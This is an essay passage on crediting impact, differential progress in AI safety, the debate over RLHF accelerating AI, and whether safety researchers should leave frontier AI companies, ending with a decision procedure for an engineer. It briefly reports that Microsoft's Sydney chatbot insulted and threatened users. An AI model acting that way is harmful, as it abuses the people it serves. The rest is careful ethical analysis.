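When several people produce something together, their counterfactual impacts may not add up to the value of the result. If two people are both needed for a result worth 100, each has a counterfactual impact of 100. If either could have produced it alone, each has an impact of zero, because the other would have produced it anyway.

The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a different method in 1953. Each person is credited with the amount they add when they join, averaged over every order in which the people could join one at a time. When both people are needed, the second to join adds all 100. When either would be enough, the first does. Each person comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 50 in both cases.

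| | Counterfactual credit | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 100 each, 200 in total | 50 each, 100 in total |
| Either would suffice | 0 each, 0 in total | 50 each, 100 in total |

Shapley credit always adds up to the value of the result, but the shares aren't always equal. If a result worth 120 requires an inventor and at least one of two equally good engineers, the inventor completes the team in four of the six orders in which the three could join, and each engineer completes it in one. The inventor therefore gets 80 and each engineer gets 20. The inventor's counterfactual credit is 120, and each engineer's is zero.

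Counterfactual credit measures what will change if someone acts, given what everyone else will do. Shapley credit divides the credit for what a group has done, which is useful for sharing a prize or a profit. Using one for the other's purpose can lead to bad decisions. If a vaccine worth 100 needs two grants of 70, and one foundation has already spent its 70, a second foundation should pay the rest, because its 70 will now produce 100. A foundation that looked only at its Shapley credit of 50 would refuse, and the first grant would be wasted.

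But if neither foundation has paid, they should compare the total of 140 with the 100 they would get, and do something else. Each might wrongly go ahead because it assumes the other's money is already committed. The opposite mistake is possible when either of two people could do a job alone. If each assumes the other will do it, neither does. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that the other person will act should put their own impact at 40, rather than zero.

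### Protective work first

Research can have a large counterfactual impact and still leave people less safe, because the same discovery may help both protection and attack. Differential development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Suppose vaccines against engineered viruses will be ready in 2030, and amateurs will be able to make such viruses in 2032. A project that brings both forward by a year leaves the two-year gap between them unchanged. If it brings the vaccines forward by six months and the viruses by a year, the gap shrinks to eighteen months.

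Hendrycks and Mazeika apply this idea to AI safety research. They warn that a researcher can raise a model's score on a safety test by making the model better at everything. For example, image classifiers that recognise ordinary pictures more accurately also tend to be better at detecting pictures unlike the ones they were trained on. A method that improves both abilities may give people nothing that general progress wouldn't have. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the unintended gains in general ability "capabilities externalities".

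Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring how much a method improves safety and how much it improves general capability, for instance on standard tests of image recognition or game playing. The research counts as a differential improvement if safety improves relative to capability. They found that some methods did this for image classifiers, making them much better at noticing strange pictures without making them much more accurate on ordinary ones.

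The proposal makes safety researchers check a claim they might otherwise take for granted. But a method could improve the ratio of safety to capability, say by tripling a system's score on a safety test while doubling its capability, and still make the system more dangerous. Hendrycks and Mazeika partly address this by advising more cautious researchers to avoid capability gains altogether. The measurements also miss effects outside the laboratory. A method that barely changes a model's test scores might make it much more pleasant to use, and so attract billions of dollars for building more capable models.

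Some researchers object that they can't study advanced dangers without advanced systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of neglected safety problems can be worked on already, and that safety researchers can leave capability to the rest of the field and study the results. This is a good reply as long as many other people are working on capability, but it doesn't help researchers outside the leading companies who can't get access to their models.

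### Training models from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training, is a hard case for all these tests. Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he wanted to make AI safer, but it also helped turn chatbots into successful products.

Christiano thought researchers needed a basic solution before they could make much progress on harder problems. He intended human feedback to lead to methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge an answer too difficult to judge unaided. He also thought researchers would learn more about how such systems fail by building them than from theory.

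Christiano answered the charge that he had sped up dangerous technology by saying that others would have developed the method once it mattered commercially. Simpler techniques, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well. He compared avoiding the method in order to slow AI down to opposing improvements to the tax system so that people would hate taxes more. He guessed that he had been among the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten. He estimated that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, which brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

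A critic replied that human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, a model OpenAI had released in 2020. In the critic's view, ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and was worth around $10 billion of added investment in AI capability, mostly because of human feedback. The critic also doubted that others would have done the work soon. Anthropic was the only other company focused on capability that had set up its own version of the method, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

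Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and designed for conversation, and because the public hadn't noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. People would have noticed soon anyway, by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He thought it made more sense to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long, than to treat $10 billion as money that would otherwise never have arrived.

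He also objected that the critic's way of assigning causes would add up to far more than the total investment. This objection is weaker, because counterfactual effects can correctly add up to more than the total, as with the two people who are both needed. If ChatGPT needed human feedback, fast chips and OpenAI's money, removing any one of them might have prevented the same $10 billion of investment. Christiano later accepted that large individual effects were compatible with the overall variation in investment.

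Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it first seemed. The critic put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so another $10 billion would increase it by 2% to 5%, a figure Christiano was probably happy to accept. Christiano guessed that the extra money would bring artificial general intelligence forward by a week or two, and that the delay would have been one to four weeks if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks, partly because the new money seemed likely to go to companies trying to build the most powerful systems. The critic was even more worried that Microsoft and Google had entered the race.

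A few months after ChatGPT's release, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, insulted and threatened some of its users. The critic thought Microsoft had trained it with the next best method after human feedback, and that its behaviour showed how much that feedback mattered. Others replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Nobody in the discussion knew for certain how Microsoft had trained it, so the episode is fairly weak evidence for either view.

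Conjecture argued that even a small advance, if it comes early, can bring a catastrophe significantly closer because progress compounds. A small early lead does grow in absolute terms, but the catastrophe doesn't necessarily arrive much sooner. Suppose capability doubles every year and someone's work raises it by 1%. Capability is then 1% higher at every later date, but it reaches any given level only about five days earlier, whether that level is two years away or twenty.

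The advance would have a bigger effect only if it raised the rate of growth. If capability grows 1% faster from now on, a level that was ten years away arrives about 36 days sooner, and one that was twenty years away about 72 days sooner. The race that the critic worries about is therefore a more serious concern than the discovery itself, because new competitors and investors may raise the growth rate for years.

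Conjecture is right, though, that small accelerations add up. If a hundred researchers each raise capability by 1%, together they bring the date in the first example forward by more than seventeen months, although each alone changes it by less than a week.

It also matters which days are lost. Christiano thought an extra week before the public noticed AI was worth little, because so few people were working on its risks at the time. He expected most of the useful safety work to happen later, on systems closer to being dangerous. If human feedback merely brought everything forward by a week, including the public reaction, safety researchers lost one of the less valuable early weeks. But they lost some of the more valuable later weeks if it also led companies to invest more afterwards.

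If others would soon have done the work anyway, its benefits are smaller as well as its harms. If another company would have developed human feedback a year later, Christiano's work made models more obedient for only one extra year and gave researchers a year's head start on later work. Christiano conceded that this head start was less useful than he had hoped. He had expected methods such as debate to start giving interesting results on fairly small models, but they needed models roughly a hundred times larger. Researchers could have worked on something suited to smaller models while they waited for others to develop human feedback. He considered this the most convincing argument against the work's impact.

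Training on users' preferences for everyday tasks is a doubtful kind of safety research by Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard, because users prefer smarter models. They suggest modelling more lasting human values instead. That would reduce the side effect on capabilities but probably not remove it, since a chatbot that people trust is also easier to sell.

Christiano's early experiments were a reasonable choice in 2017, when hardly anyone was trying to train models on human judgements and nobody knew whether it would work. The case would be much weaker today for a researcher who wanted to improve a commercial chatbot's feedback training, because companies have strong reasons to pay for that work themselves. Conjecture demands overwhelming evidence for any claim that advancing capability will help safety. Such claims deserve suspicion, because money and prestige already encourage people to look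 for arguments that support them, and a single group can act on those arguments without anyone else's agreement. But demanding overwhelming evidence would also rule out many early experiments whose value nobody could have known in advance.

### Joining or leaving a frontier developer

For many researchers, where they work matters more than which method they choose. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, asks those who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He writes that for years he played down the arguments of colleagues who thought AI was unsafe, because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He argues that the companies' safety teams aren't slowing a dangerous race enough, and that the teams' work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier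 to ship.

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports Jacob Coxon's view that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. Coxon had left Anthropic a month earlier, after three years of research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He said OpenAI's staff hadn't fully grasped what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were trying to win the race because they believed no rival would be as careful.

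In early October David Robinson left OpenAI, where he had led the writing of safety reports for twelve product launches. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports his argument that OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and then fixing the problems "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. He wanted AI companies to be as careful as nuclear power stations, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was continuing to strengthen its safety practices.

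Coxon's departure and Robinson's probably had quite different direct effects. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text, according to his statement in Revkin (2026), *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. His departure reduced the effort going into capability, at least until Anthropic replaced him. Robinson's took an experienced person away from safety reporting. Someone who believes the companies are going too fast therefore has a clearer reason to leave a job like Coxon's than one like Robinson's.

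The best argument for staying in a safety job starts with Bengio's concession that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than the public. They can examine models before release and may be able to persuade the people in charge to delay. If everyone worried about safety left, their replacements would probably be less worried, and the companies might carry on at almost the same speed.

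Some of this influence depends on the job. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Carlsmith announced that he was leaving a large charitable funder to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude and the document that sets out how it should behave. Philosophers outside the company can criticise that document, but they can't rewrite it. If Carlsmith made the model more honest than another candidate would have, that would be a counterfactual benefit. It would be smaller if the company would have made the same changes without him.

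Employees can also criticise their companies without resigning. After Coxon left, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote in a personal capacity that concern among AI developers' staff tended to rise with seniority. These statements carried extra weight because both men still worked there, though Coxon's resignation prompted them.

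A resignation can prompt other people to act. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says that Coxon's departure made him want to explain his own sooner. He was moving to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems, because he thought competition led every frontier company to spend too little on safety. His move shows that someone can leave a company and stay in the field. But Nolan notes that dramatic resignations have become fairly common in AI, so each new one may attract less attention unless the person has something new to reveal.

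Someone in a safety job also has to consider whether their presence helps the company release a dangerous system. Suppose the hypothetical laboratory is almost certain to release its maximal system, which has a one in 1,000 chance of killing 100 million people. A safety researcher who reduces that risk by one in a million more than her replacement would prevents about 100 expected deaths. But if her good reputation makes release 0.1 percentage points more likely, that adds about 100 expected deaths and saves only about five people in the first year. Even a small effect on the decision to release could cancel almost all the benefit of her safety work.

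Nobody can measure effects that small, but a researcher can ask what the safety team has changed. One who can point to a delayed launch or a repaired fault has much better grounds for staying than one who has written several reports that managers ignored. Bengio quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted that the race would happen and just tried to make their own work as safe as possible. That attitude is sensible if their work makes a difference, but it could also be a way to avoid finding out whether it does.

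Both sides of this dispute have interests at stake. In September 2026 Nolan reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. Staff who own shares would have a strong financial reason to believe that they should stay. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safer AI, and his appeal asks people to join it or organisations like it. He is open about this, and it doesn't make him wrong, but a reader should compare the work he offers with their current job instead of assuming that any job outside the companies must be better.

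There is no good general answer to whether safety-minded people should leave their company. The case for leaving is strongest for those who speed up capability and whose work the company couldn't easily replace. It is weakest for those who can show they have stopped something dangerous and would speak publicly if the company ignored them.

### An inventor without a single moral theory

Most of these comparisons assume that people can put different effects on the same scale. In *Ethics of AI-based invention* (2023), Andy Matuschak, who designs tools for reading and learning, describes how he made decisions without accepting any one moral theory. He wanted to build a new reading interface that used a language model, and he drew on utilitarianism, Christianity, Buddhism and several other traditions because he thought each was useful but incomplete.

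A utilitarian acquaintance told Matuschak not to worry about speeding up AI, since it was moving so fast that nobody would notice any effect he had. Matuschak agreed about the direct effect but thought the indirect effects might be larger. Young designers followed his work, start-ups copied it, and investors might put more money into AI if his demonstrations looked impressive. He decided to publish only work he expected to have significant social benefit, and to avoid hyping his own or other people's AI systems.

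He also asked what would happen if everyone followed the rule he was tempted to follow. One designer who automates a task has little effect on employment, but thousands doing so at the same time could put people out of work faster than they could retrain. He therefore decided to avoid any AI system likely to directly displace many jobs until workers had better protection. This ruled out self-driving cars, a conclusion he accepted but disliked because so many people die in road accidents.

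We can apply his own test to that decision. If every engineer refused to work on self-driving cars until governments had strengthened unemployment support, and the RAND estimates are right, the delay could lead to hundreds of thousands of deaths. Matuschak anticipated this objection. He said he wasn't giving up on the cars, and he proposed taxing the savings from them to support displaced drivers. His refusal does little harm while other engineers carry on, but the same rule for the whole industry would need an end date or a condition for ending it.

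The most useful part of his essay is about his own motives. He noticed that some projects attracted him because he wanted approval or feared seeming out of date. He also asked himself whether he felt he was trying to "get away with" something. Such feelings are a good reason to check the argument again, but they can't show whether a project is harmful, since people can feel guilty about harmless work and proud of dangerous work.

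Matuschak was wary of moral theories that require people to take on particular projects. He spent more time looking for something useful to do in AI safety research, but he didn't switch to it. His position avoids some of the demandingness problem, but it also means his commitments are mostly about what not to build, so they are more useful for excluding bad projects than for choosing the best of several good ones.

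### A procedure for choosing

An engineer can combine these tests even if she doesn't know all the numbers. Suppose the laboratory has offered her a job on the maximal system. The limited system is already in use, and the laboratory will release the maximal one as soon as it is finished.

1. **List the real alternatives.** She should compare the job with the best other work she would actually do, which might be improving the limited system or testing AI for a regulator. If she hasn't chosen a field, scale, tractability and neglectedness can help her draw up the list.

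2. **Estimate what her choice would change.** If she would be one of fifty engineers and the laboratory would need three months to replace her, joining might bring the system forward by about two days. At 5,000 extra lives a year, that saves about 27 people. She should make the same estimate for her other options and for the work her replacement would otherwise do.

3. **Include the risk.** Suppose safety researchers are halving p every year. Releasing the system two days earlier then makes it about 0.4% more dangerous. If p is one in 1,000, that means about 380 expected deaths, and joining does far more harm than good. If p is one in 100,000, it means about four, and joining does some good. Since so much depends on p, she should find out who estimated it and how.

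4. **Look for indirect effects.** Her work might attract investors, give a rival a reason to hurry, or help somebody to build a weapon. For safety research, she should ask for separate measurements of safety and general capability.

5. **Check what the numbers leave out.** A favourable total doesn't give the laboratory a right to endanger people who haven't agreed to it. She should also ask what would happen if everyone in her position made the same choice.

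6. **Check for self-interest.** She should write down what she would gain from each option, including money, status, interesting work and the approval of her friends. Then she should imagine that the pay and prestige were reversed, and see whether she would still find the argument convincing. Resigning publicly can bring attention and admiration, so she should apply the same test to that. It also helps to show the reasoning to someone who knows the field and has nothing to gain from her decision.

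7. **Decide in advance what would change her mind.** If she joins, she could resolve to leave if the laboratory released the system without an outside review or punished someone for reporting a fault. She should give a copy of these conditions to a friend and set a date to go through them together, preferably before her shares become valuable.
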